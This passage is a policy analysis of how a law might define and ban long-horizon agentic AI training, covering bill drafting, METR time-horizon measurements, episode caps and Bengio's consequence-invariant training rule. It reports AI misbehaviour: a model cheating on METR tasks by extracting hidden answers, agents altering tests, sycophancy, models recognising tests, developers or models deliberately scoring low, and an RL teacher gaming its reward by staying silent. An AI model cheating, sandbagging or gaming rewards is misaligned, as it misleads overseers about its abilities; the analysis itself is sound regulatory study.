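Only the approved list can treat the two differently based on method, and only if it describes the methods in enough detail. S. 2938 has no method-based trigger. The sponsors' summary and press accounts of H.R. 10538 don't mention one either, although the new department could presumably write one into its rules. Anyone who wants a statute against long-horizon agentic training would have to draft its central definition from scratch.

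### How exact does the definition have to be?

TsviBT, a writer on the forum LessWrong, asked whether vague wording would be a problem for a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), since "the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time". Murder, for example, depends on what the killer intended, which nobody can observe, but courts still decide murder cases.

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who works on AI safety, mainly criticizes proposals to ban whatever could lead to human extinction. Hernández argues that such a rule can't be applied until the harm has happened, and extinction "leaves no survivors to enforce it". The essay proposes that the law instead forbid measurable precursors and impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent or carelessness. Hernández offers autonomous replication,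 the ability to gather resources at scale, and systematic deception as illustrations of such precursors.

Hernández argues that vague terms are more dangerous in an AGI ban than in murder law, because society can absorb a wrong verdict in a murder trial but not a wrong decision about AGI. The threat of prison also discourages people from coming close to what the law counts as murder, whereas an AGI ban would probably follow the EU AI Act and rely mostly on fines. Hernández expects companies to treat such a ban as multinationals treat tax law, observing the letter while avoiding perhaps 80% of its effect, though this figure is an impression and not a measurement. In the comments, Hernández says that TsviBT's post inspired much of the essay and that the post's ideas are right, so the two disagree less than it seems.

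The essay takes nuclear arms control as its model, arguing that treaties succeeded by setting thresholds, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, instead of banning weapons that might end humanity. The comparison is useful, but inspectors use the 8 kg figure to determine how small a loss they must be able to detect. It is the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Countries can lawfully hold tonnes of plutonium if they account for it.

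If a law forbade agentic episodes longer than some limit, that limit would likewise determine how precise inspectors' measurements must be. The 8 kg figure for plutonium is based on how much a bomb needs, but nobody knows the number of steps or hours at which agentic training becomes dangerous, so lawmakers would have to choose a limit, much as they choose a speed limit.

Hernández's suggested precursors, replication and deception, have another drawback. They are abilities of a finished model, so officials would again discover them only by testing after training, whereas plutonium exists before the bomb does. A training method is a precursor in the same sense as plutonium, because the developer has to choose it and set it up before the model exists. Hernández does not propose banning a training method, but the essay's argument supports such a ban better than it supports the essay's own examples.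 Hernández also sees little value in compute limits, expecting policymakers to fall back on them and companies to work around them.

### Bright lines and general standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "No more than 50 km/h" is a rule, often called a bright line, and "drive with due care" is a standard. A rule lets people know in advance what is allowed and makes violations easy to prove, but it prohibits some harmless conduct and allows some dangerous conduct. A standard fits the individual case better, but leaves its meaning to whoever decides the case.

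Courts usually clarify a vague standard through precedent, but that would work poorly here. They have worked out what due care means for drivers over thousands of cases. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so there would be few cases, and each could easily last longer than the product it concerned. The first few disputes would have to settle the meaning of "long-horizon", and some of the models in question would already be in use.

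But the tax comparison is a reason not to rely on bright lines alone. Tax codes are full of exact rules, and avoidance schemes largely consist of arranging one's affairs to get around them. Governments have responded with broad anti-avoidance provisions that let authorities disregard arrangements whose only real purpose is to escape tax. An agentic-training law could similarly combine a numerical limit for ordinary cases with a general clause against training designed to evade it. Sanders and Casar include something like this, since their penalties apply to anyone who attempts "to violate or circumvent" the bans.

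Advance approval is another way to handle vague wording. Roll Call reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would make companies submit plans to the department before development and obtain final approval before public release. A developer unsure whether a particular run was allowed would then get an answer before starting it. This suits an industry with few companies and very expensive projects. It also gives officials wide discretion, and they would need enough expertise to distinguish between RL environments.

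### What prison sentences require

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that employees could also be barred from the industry for ten years. Fines alone might well fail to deter developers. The minimum fine under S. 2938 comes to $365 million a year, which a developer that spends billions on data centres might decide to pay.

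A vague definition is harder to defend when violators face prison, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. One of S. 2938's descriptions of a "loss-of-control scenario" is a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would include a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. That breadth is tolerable in a bill that sets out what officials must study, but it would be absurd in the definition of a crime.

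Intent is a separate obstacle, as *Staples v. United States* (1994) shows. Federal law treats a gun as a machine gun if it fires automatically or if someone could readily restore it to do so, much as both AI bills include systems that someone could easily modify into superintelligence. The defendant owned a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically, and he said it had never done so while he had it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made it a machine gun. It was reluctant to assume that Congress had meant to create a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison without requiring that knowledge.

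Applied to AI, that reasoning would favour a developer charged with building a superintelligence. The company could reply that it had set out to make a coding assistant and did not know what the model could do, and given the state of testing, this might be true. A ban on a training method is much easier to fit into criminal law, because prosecutors would not need to show what the model had become. A developer does not run thousands of sandboxes with tools, tests and rewards by accident, and the people who wrote the training configuration know how many actions an episode allows.

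The same principle limits Hernández's reliance on strict liability. Hernández cites violating US export controls as an example of an offence that requires no intent. That is true for administrative fines, but criminal punishment requires a wilful violation. A workable statute would probably also need two levels, with strict liability for fines and loss of a licence, and prison only for people who knew what kind of training they were running.

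### Who changes the definition?

Any wording precise enough for prosecutors will need revision, and the drafts differ on who should revise it. S. 2938 lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but the change takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution. That protects companies from a capricious official, but it could also leave the 10²⁶ threshold in place for years after everyone agrees it is wrong. According to Wilkins, the Sanders–Casar bill would give the Secretary total authority to define "advanced" AI and to adjust the threshold as the technology changes. In Europe, the Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure without a new act, though Parliament and the governments can object.

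An agentic-training ban seems to need the fast procedure, at least for adding methods. There is precedent for this even where violations can lead to prison: US officials can add drugs to the schedules that criminal law enforces. An addition could apply only to conduct after it took effect, so drafters would have to decide whether developers could finish training runs that were legal when they began or would have to stop them partway. Loosening the definition is less urgent, so a legislature could reasonably keep that decision for itself.

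### Objections to banning at all

Some critics object to the substance as well as the wording. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Supporters of a rule against one training method could argue that it is more measured, since chatbots and mathematical models would stay legal. Developers would still see it as a substantial concession, because the agents they now sell depend on that method.

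Casar says that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. President Trump expressed the underlying worry more bluntly in September, when he told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Narrowing the ban does little to address this worry and may make it worse, because a foreign laboratory that kept training agents would gain an advantage in the same products that American companies had given up. Evidence of that training would also be harder to get than evidence of a large data centre. Sanders and Casar would make an international ban official US policy, and the MIRI draft starts from a treaty. Congress may now be less of an obstacle. When the bill was introduced, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass under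 Republican control. Democrats won a majority in the November elections, and Wilkins reports that the bill is gaining support, though more moderate Democrats have not yet committed to it.

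## How could a law measure the length of a task?

A statute against long-horizon training needs a threshold that separates long episodes from short ones, and a unit for measuring them. Drafters could count the model's actions, the tokens it writes, the minutes that elapse or the hours a skilled person would need for the same task. They could also regulate the discount factor γ, the setting that makes later rewards count for less. The choice matters because each measure ranks the six sample runs in a different order.

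The table gives one plausible episode for each run. The figures are illustrative and assume a language model that writes 60 tokens a second. Run F has two rows because it covers both a chess engine and a warehouse robot, which have little in common.

| Run | Actions | Tokens written | Clock time | Skilled human's time | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: next-word pretraining | None | None | No episode | No task | None |
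| B: single reply | 1 | 500 | 8 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 |
| C: olympiad mathematics | 1 | 50,000 | 14 minutes | 90 minutes | 1 |
| D: software work with tools | 300 | 600,000 | 3.5 hours | 3 working days | 1 |
| E: imitation of recordings of D | None (300 recorded) | None (600,000 recorded) | No episode (3.5 hours recorded) | 3 working days | None |
| F: chess engine | 80 | None | 3 seconds | 4 hours | 1 |
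| F: warehouse robot | 3,000 | None | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.999 |

A limit of 50 actions would catch the software work, but also the chess engine and the robot. A limit of 30,000 tokens would catch the software work and the mathematics. A limit of two hours of elapsed time looks better, since only run D exceeds it. A limit of one working day, measured by how long a person would need for the task, would also exclude chess and olympiad problems, but it would catch a model that spends a few minutes on a theorem that would take a mathematician a month.

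### Actions, tokens and minutes

Actions in a log are easy to count once someone has decided what counts as one action. In the formal scheme of Zhang and colleagues, a single action may be a sequence of smaller ones. An agent can send fifty commands one at a time or all together in a script. Good agents tend to use the script. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents need fewer actions than people because they often write a program in one go.

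Tokens are harder to bundle, but better models need fewer of them for the same work. The *Think Fast* problem set tests what models can do without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concludes that Astra solves about half of the problems that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra has nearly exhausted the problem set. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models' no-CoT time horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. A fixed token limit would therefore allow more work as models improved.

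Clock time depends on the hardware. In run D, the model spends about 167 minutes writing and its tools take another 42. If the developer makes the model write ten times as fast, the episode takes 59 minutes, so a task that would take a human three days fits under the two-hour limit. Running the tests in parallel would shorten it further. A developer can also inflate clock time. When Anthropic advertised a model that had worked for 30 hours, a comment in *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread, pointed out that anyone could get the same figure from a much older model by slowing it down.

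### The discount factor

RL theory has its own measure of how far ahead an agent looks. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its full value, so an agent that earned 1 at every step forever would value the whole stream at

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

In reinforcement learning, a reward's weight is multiplied by the discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. The sum of these weights over all future steps, 1/(1 − γ), is called the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 steps when γ is 0.999. A law could forbid any γ above 0.99, and an inspector could look for the value in the training configuration.

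When γ equals 1, the formula divides by zero. Delayed rewards count in full, and only the end of the episode limits how far ahead consequences count. This seems to be normal for language models. Zhang and colleagues' survey sets γ to 1 for RL on single replies, noting that such training needs no discount factor. For agents, the survey puts γ between 0 and 1, but published training methods often omit it. Amazon's method gives every part of an attempt the same credit, which amounts to γ = 1. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's task with a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end and no discount factor.

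Requiring a lower γ would not achieve much either. If run D used 0.99 per action, success after 300 actions would be worth about 5% of its full value and failure would be worth nothing, so the training would still favour success. Discounting changes what an agent should do only when a late reward competes with an earlier one, or when one route to success is quicker than another. A software task with tests at the end has no earlier reward. A limit on γ would also have to specify the unit. Actions in run D average 2,000 tokens, so an effective horizon of 100 actions corresponds to γ = 0.99 if the developer discounts per action and γ = 0.999995 if it discounts per token.

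### Measuring work in human hours

A law could measure a task's length by how long a human takes to do it, which doesn't depend on the machine's speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made this measure well known. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a given model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not mean the model can run unattended for that long.

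METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

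P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h the 50% time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks. A statute would have to say which success rate it meant, since the choice changes the answer fourfold in this example.

The law would also have to specify whose working time counts. METR's testers start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer, and METR thinks that someone who already knew the project would often be faster. METR also excludes work that anyone could easily divide up. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but counts a long debugging job in full because each repair exposes problems that make sense only in light of the earlier ones. A law would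 need the same exclusion, or a developer could exceed the limit just by putting many short exercises in one file.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. The models did worse where success is hard to check. In one exercise they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

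### How exact are the figures?

METR's time-horizon estimates are good enough to show a trend but too imprecise for a legal limit. Until the November update, METR's task set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR regarded any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a typical result of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator with a 24-hour limit could not have told from this result whether the model was legal.

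GPT-5.6 Sol was worse, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) worked out three horizons from the same runs:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
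| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. A court could hardly choose between them on technical grounds, because the choice depends on whether an agent that breaks into the answer file has shown ability or misconduct, and for a law about dangerous agents it has arguably shown both.

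The measured horizon also depends on the method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. *How to game the METR plot* describes a 2025 case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but had an official horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours and this pulled the curve down.

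Errors in the human timings also affect the measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically fast or slow. Forecasters care mostly about the doubling time, while a legal limit depends on the horizon itself. A low limit has another problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A 10-minute limit would therefore separate tasks that are about equally difficult for the model.

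Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company said its agents succeeded at 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its own researchers had delegated to them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both statements can be true, because delegated work is messier than a well-defined task. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon. A company that wanted a low official figure would argue for using messy tasks in the measurement.

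### Why a model's score cannot classify its training

Even an exact time horizon would describe a finished model, but the proposed ban applies to a training run. *Elastic Horizon* includes tests on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which an agent has to do tasks such as sending payments and managing email. A model with 7 billion weights completed 2.1% of the tasks before agentic RL and 39.5% afterwards. A model from the same family with 32 billion weights completed 39.1% without that training. An inspector who saw only the scores of 39.5% and 39.1% could not tell which model had gone through the training that the law was meant to forbid.

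A ban based on such scores would let a developer train a model as an agent for months as long as it stayed weak, and might prohibit a large model that got its ability some other way. Training on short episodes may also produce ability on long tasks. The score also depends on the scaffold, which the developer can replace after training. Companies have so far had good reason to score as high as they can on these tests. Under a legal ceiling they would want to score low, and making a model do badly is much easier than proving that it could have done better.

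Legislators could instead apply human time to the tasks used in training, which would at least measure the training itself, but the number of tasks would make this expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. The hardware-engineering project OriGent used 8,861 tasks. If each took a specialist four hours, timing them twice would take about 71,000 hours and cost roughly $22 million at the same rate. Developers would therefore estimate the times, probably with an AI model, and regulators would spend much of their time disputing the estimates.

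### How developers set the limit now

Developers already cap the length of episodes, mostly to save computing time. Zhang, Meng and colleagues trained separate models with caps from 10 to 80 actions, giving a reward of zero to any agent that reached the cap without finishing the task. On AppWorld, the small model's score, based on the best of eight attempts, rose from about 17% with a cap of 10 to about 60% with a cap of 30. Scores were similar with caps between 30 and 60. On a second set of tests, which involved calling software functions over several turns, scores were similar with caps from 20 to 50, though training with a cap of 50 was unstable.

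Other developers change the cap during training. One published schedule raises it from 15 actions to 20, 30 and then 50, and another raises it steadily from 10 to 50. Elastic Horizon, the method the paper is named after, adjusts the cap to the agent. It finds the number of actions that 90% of recent successful attempts stayed within, adds 10 to get a target, and moves the cap a tenth of the way towards that target. If the cap is 15 and 90% of successful attempts took 14 actions or fewer, the target is 24 and the next cap is 15.9. The cap shrinks if successful attempts get shorter. The small model did better on AppWorld with this method than with a fixed cap of 15 or 50.

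A moving cap makes it awkward for a developer to tell a regulator in advance how long its episodes will be, but the developer could declare the maximum, which is fixed even in Elastic Horizon. The law should apply to the longest episode, not the average. If the four stages of the first schedule were equally long, the average cap would be 28.75 actions, just under a limit of 30, even though the model spent the last quarter of its training with a cap of 50.

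### A wording that mostly works

The best unit is probably a variant of the action count: the number of times the outside world answers the model. Faster chips do not change it, and the training software has to record each answer anyway in order to pass it to the model. A script with fifty commands returns one answer if the model cannot react until the script has finished. A clause along these lines would cover most of the difficulties so far:

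> No developer may adjust the weights of a general-purpose AI model based on the result of an episode in which the model, or any program acting for it, either received more than 30 responses from outside the model after the task description, or received at least one such response and wrote more than 100,000 tokens. If an episode starts from files or memory left by an earlier episode, the two count as one episode.

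The token limit is meant to stop developers from packing a week of work into 30 enormous scripts. It applies only when something outside the model responds, so it doesn't restrict how long run C can reason. The words "any program acting for it" prevent a model from handing its work to ten copies of itself with 25 responses each, and the last sentence prevents a developer from cutting one long project into short episodes. Runs A, B and C would be legal, but run D would not. The chess engine and the robot would be exempt because they are not general-purpose models.

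Run E would also be legal, because the model only copies recordings. Measuring a task's length can't settle whether choosing the successful recordings amounts to a reward, because that question is about the training signal.

The clause would still forbid some harmless training. A mathematics model that used a calculator 31 times would break it, and so would a customer-service chatbot that practised on conversations with 40 customer replies. A tutoring model that remembered its pupil between practice lessons would reach the limit within a few lessons, even short ones.

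The opposite errors are more serious. A system built only to attack computer networks is not general-purpose, so its developer could train it on episodes of any length. Thirty responses may also be plenty for an agent to find and alter the program that scores it. On AppWorld, a cap of 30 barely reduced the small model's success, while a cap of 10 eliminated most of it. A limit would therefore have to be much lower than 30 to make a real difference there, and it would then catch more calculators and chatbots. As models learn to do more with each action, any fixed limit will allow more capable agents every year.

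## Can agency be defined by what the training rewards?

A limit on episode length doesn't depend on what the model is learning to do, so it treats a chatbot that practises on 40 customer replies the same as an agent that practises breaking into a computer with 40 commands. A law could instead regulate the training signal, which is the information the training code uses to change the weights. The most exact rule of this kind comes from Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, who are trying to design an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals.

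### Three components of agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are what a system can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move at all, has none, however intelligent they are. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would remove most of the risk of losing control.

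The legal forms discussed earlier fit this scheme fairly well. A limit on autonomous use restricts affordances, and a compute threshold restricts intelligence. But anyone who holds the weights can restore affordances by connecting tools, and intelligence is what customers are paying for. The remaining property is goal-directedness, which depends more on how the developer trains the model.

Goal-directedness alone, though, is too broad for a statute. On this account, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match its labels has no goal, but it acquires a preference if the developer counts one class twice as heavily as another. A cancer-screening program that treats a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm would therefore be slightly goal-directed. A language model that only predicts human text has no goal, but preference training usually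 gives it one.

### Requirement 3.36

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states the narrower rule as Requirement 3.36. The rule forbids any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a model because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. It applies to the training objective (the measure that training improves), the update rule (how the code changes the weights) and checkpoint selection (which saved version the developer keeps). Training that meets this requirement is called consequence-invariant.

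Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about shares. The first part of the rule stops the company from scoring the model by its customers' profits. The second stops it from making larger updates on conversations that earned somebody money, even if the score is unchanged. The third stops it from training ten versions purely on prediction and keeping the one whose customers profited most. The company also could not replace its customers with a second model that estimates their reactions, because the rule covers predicted consequences too.

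The rule on checkpoints applies even to accuracy if the developer measures it after release. A forecaster judged on its published forecasts can improve its score by forecasting better or by influencing events so they are easier to predict.

The model may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. Training penalizes it for predicting the share price wrongly, but not for affecting the price through its answers. If the company later observes the effects of its model's answers, it may add them to the data for a new training run as ordinary facts about the world.

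A mathematical version of the rule deals with cases where many different forecasts would be equally accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and a model publishes the probability that it will go up. Any published probability between 25% and 75% becomes the true one, so every forecast in that range is correct. A model could therefore forecast 75% whenever the number was below 7 and 25% whenever it was above, which would steer the number towards 7 without the model ever making an incorrect forecast.

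To rule this out, the mathematical version uses a test that swaps equally likely futures. If two models are equally accurate, and swapping the futures they bring about would change which one scores higher, then the training depends on consequences. The same test can apply to a finished model. In the example, the test swaps up and down, so a model that passes must pull towards −7 exactly as it pulls towards 7, and cannot home in on either. It could still steer towards zero, because the swap doesn't move zero.

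Bengio and colleagues concede that this property is hard to certify from a model's behaviour and leave its exact relation to the plain wording for future work. A statute would have to use the plain wording, and inspectors would have to examine the training itself.

The reason to withhold the signal is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a model screens a mental-health chatbot's messages, and harming 100 users would require it to pass 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Training that rewarded the harm could produce such a model step by step, but without that reward it could do so only by accident. Independence is assumed only for illustration, as noted in the paper, and errors with a common cause would be much more likely. The full argument also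 assumes that training does not favour dangerous models for some other reason. It relies on specially labelled data and a screening system as well, so a law that adopted only Requirement 3.36 would provide only part of the protection.

### A draft legal test

The phrase "because of" is one of three in the requirement that would be hard to apply in court. A developer rewards correct mathematical answers because it wants users to get correct answers, which is a desired consequence, so the phrase could cover this training too. The legal test should be what the reward signal depends on, regardless of why the developer chose it.

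The word "deploying" is also open to dispute. A lawyer defending run D (hours of software work with tools) would argue that the agent never left its sandbox, so nobody deployed it. Bengio and colleagues plainly don't intend this reading, since they say their design excludes training a model on its own interactions and the results of those interactions.

The requirement also covers model selection, but not data selection. When OriGent's developers trained their hardware-engineering agent by imitation, neither the objective nor the update rule referred to success, because the developers had already discarded the failed sessions. The paper separately assumes that nobody has curated the data to bring about a particular effect.

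A clause with those gaps closed might read:

> No developer may train a general-purpose AI model with a signal that depends on what happens, or on what a person or program predicts will happen, after anyone or anything uses the output of an AI model. This applies whether the signal is the measure that training improves or is used to change the weights, choose between versions of the model, or choose AI outputs as training data. Using an output in training or testing counts as use, but checking it with an approved checker does not. An approved checker compares the output with fixed material or fixed rules and does not run it as a program.

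| Training practice | Requirement 3.36 as written | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|
| A: next-word pretraining | Allowed | Allowed |
| B: preference training on single replies | Forbidden, as its authors read it | Forbidden |
| C: mathematics without tools | Probably allowed | Allowed with an approved checker |
| D: long software work with tools | Meant to be forbidden, but open to argument | Forbidden |
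| E: imitation of recorded agent sessions | Allowed | Forbidden if the developer kept AI sessions because they succeeded |
| F: chess engine or warehouse robot | Same as run D | Exempt, because not general-purpose |
| Choosing between versions by user engagement | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Retraining on data the model has influenced | Allowed in a later run | Allowed, with conditions |
| RL on machine-checked proofs | Probably allowed | Allowed with an approved checker |

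This definition covers Run B, which may be surprising because a single reply has the shortest possible horizon. But a worker who compares two replies is reacting to them, and the training makes the preferred reaction more likely. Bengio and colleagues give preference training as an example of rewarding outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them, and they cite sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as an existing form of misalignment. This definition therefore gives different results from the one based on length. It would ban the ordinary method of making a chatbot polite but allow training a model to reason for hours about a theorem.

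The exemption for run F rests on a separate suggestion in the 2025 paper that people might operate a narrow agent safely if its knowledge and permitted actions stay within its speciality. However, the paper warns that several narrow agents could collude.

### Engagement, influenced data and proofs

Choosing versions by user engagement is a weaker form of training than RL. A company that picked the best of 16 versions every week would get at most four bits of information each time about what keeps users coming back, or 208 bits a year. One of Amazon's longer RL runs had 300 updates of 32 attempts each. If each attempt either passed or failed, the 9,600 attempts supplied at most 9,600 bits, so the yearly maximum from weekly choices is about 2% of the maximum from that run. The weekly choices would still select for an effect on people, though no single release would look like a training run.

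Retraining on data that AI outputs have influenced is harder to police because it is almost unavoidable. The web contains a lot of AI-written text, and people are more likely to share the answers they like. A ban on any influence would outlaw pretraining. The clause forbids only choosing AI outputs by their effects, so a developer could collect web pages in general but could not assemble a set of its own model's most-shared replies. The developer would also have to compare versions of the model on data fixed before either was released. Otherwise, a version that had made the world more predictable would look like a better forecaster.

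With machine-checked proofs, the model writes a proof and a small program accepts or rejects it. The proof's validity does not depend on anyone's reaction or on the state of the world, and Bengio and colleagues count proven statements as factual data. A software test also returns a fixed verdict on a piece of text, so treating tests differently needs a justification. The draft clause relies on the practical difference that a proof checker reads what the model wrote, while a test suite runs it. Code that runs can alter the tests or look for the answer file, as OpenAI's agents did. Some proof languages also let a proof run programs during checking, so an approved checker would have to disable that feature. A mistake in the checker would still let a model earn reward for a false proof, but the model could not use the checker to reach anything else.

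### Useful training that the test would forbid

The clause would stop a developer from training a tutoring model on whether its pupils later passed their exams, or a medical model on whether its patients recovered. It would also forbid RL on short programming exercises, because the tests run the code. These are among the most natural ways to make a model useful, and most people would call their goals good. Developers could still teach a model politeness or programming by training it to imitate examples that people had written.

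Safety training would suffer as well, because penalising a model for explaining how to make a weapon penalises it for a predicted consequence, and so does keeping the version that testers judge least harmful. Requirement 3.36 deliberately has the same effect. Bengio and colleagues exclude rewards for consequences even when the reward favours avoiding harm. In their design, a separate screening program withholds dangerous answers after training, so the model itself never learns to prefer one outcome over another.

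A law could hardly forbid a company from rejecting a dangerous model. It could allow testers to veto a release without letting them rank the versions, but the difference shrinks each time the developer retrains and tries again. If only the tenth version passes, the developer has selected for passing, and if Cohen is right about testing, that version may have passed partly because it can recognise tests. The exemption would need to limit the number of attempts, or at least require developers to report the failures.

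### Does agency depend on the observer?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that examining a system alone can settle whether it is an agent. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a choice the observer has to make first.

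Any system can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° behaves as if it had the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock could be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is also consistent with a reward of zero for everything. An observer needs a further principle to separate real goals from silly ones, such as whether the goal helps predict what the system does. Abel and colleagues make this argument philosophically and leave a formal proof for later work.

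This would be a serious objection to a law that banned "agents" and left judges to recognise them. It is a weaker objection to a rule about training signals, because an inspector can establish what a reward was computed from without deciding whether the model wants anything. But the draft clause depends on when something "uses" an output, so it still has to settle where the model ends. If a developer may treat the model and its sandbox as one system, the 300 commands of run D count as internal reasoning, followed by a single answer.

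The law can define the weights and the text the model writes to itself as part of the agent, and every other program as outside it. This boundary is arbitrary, but Abel and colleagues show that somebody has to choose one, and legislatures routinely set arbitrary boundaries, such as the age at which a person becomes an adult. The choice will sometimes produce odd results. For example, multiplying two numbers would count as thinking if the model did it without tools, but as acting on the world if it used a calculator that the regulator hadn't approved.

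### Goals without rewards

A model might also acquire goals that no signal rewarded. Human text is full of people who want things, and a model trained to continue that text may learn to behave like them. Bengio and colleagues think that pretraining plausibly teaches a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that preference training makes the problem worse. They therefore propose a different design from an ordinary language model. It labels most text as a record that somebody made a claim, so that the model treats a wish as a fact about the person who wrote it.

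Run A passes the draft clause, so on this view the law would allow a source of the goals it was meant to prevent. Cohen, who co-wrote both of Bengio's papers, considers imitation much safer than RL because a good imitator is only about as effective as the person it imitates. The 2025 paper responds that a model imitates nearly all writers at once, can run as multiple copies, and can search faster than any of those writers, so it isn't strictly limited to human-level ability.

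The evidence does not yet show whether models learn to deceive people or resist replacement by imitating text in pretraining or through the rewards in preference training. Many of the experiments that found this behavior used finished chatbots, which had been through both kinds of training. A legislator concerned about imitation would need a rule about training data as well as the rule about training signals, and the data rule would apply to every existing large language model.

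### An exemption for light RL

Developers would probably miss preference training more than anything else on the forbidden list, and they could ask for an exemption for RL that changes a model only slightly. Many already add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the pretrained one. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much evidence a text gives, on average, that the trained model wrote it rather than the pretrained one, expressed in nats. At 10 nats, typical behaviour of the trained model would appear in the pretrained model roughly once in 22,000 attempts, since e¹⁰ is about 22,026.

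*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a penalty cannot be relied on to control an advanced agent. In the experiment, one copy of the language model Mixtral played a student, and another copy, trained by RL, played the teacher. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and higher scores earned the teacher more reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

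When allowed to diverge from the original model by 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and silence left room for many turns. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats, but further silence added almost no divergence because the original model already tended to continue patterns. With 10 nats, the teacher learned this behavior only partly. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat version 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

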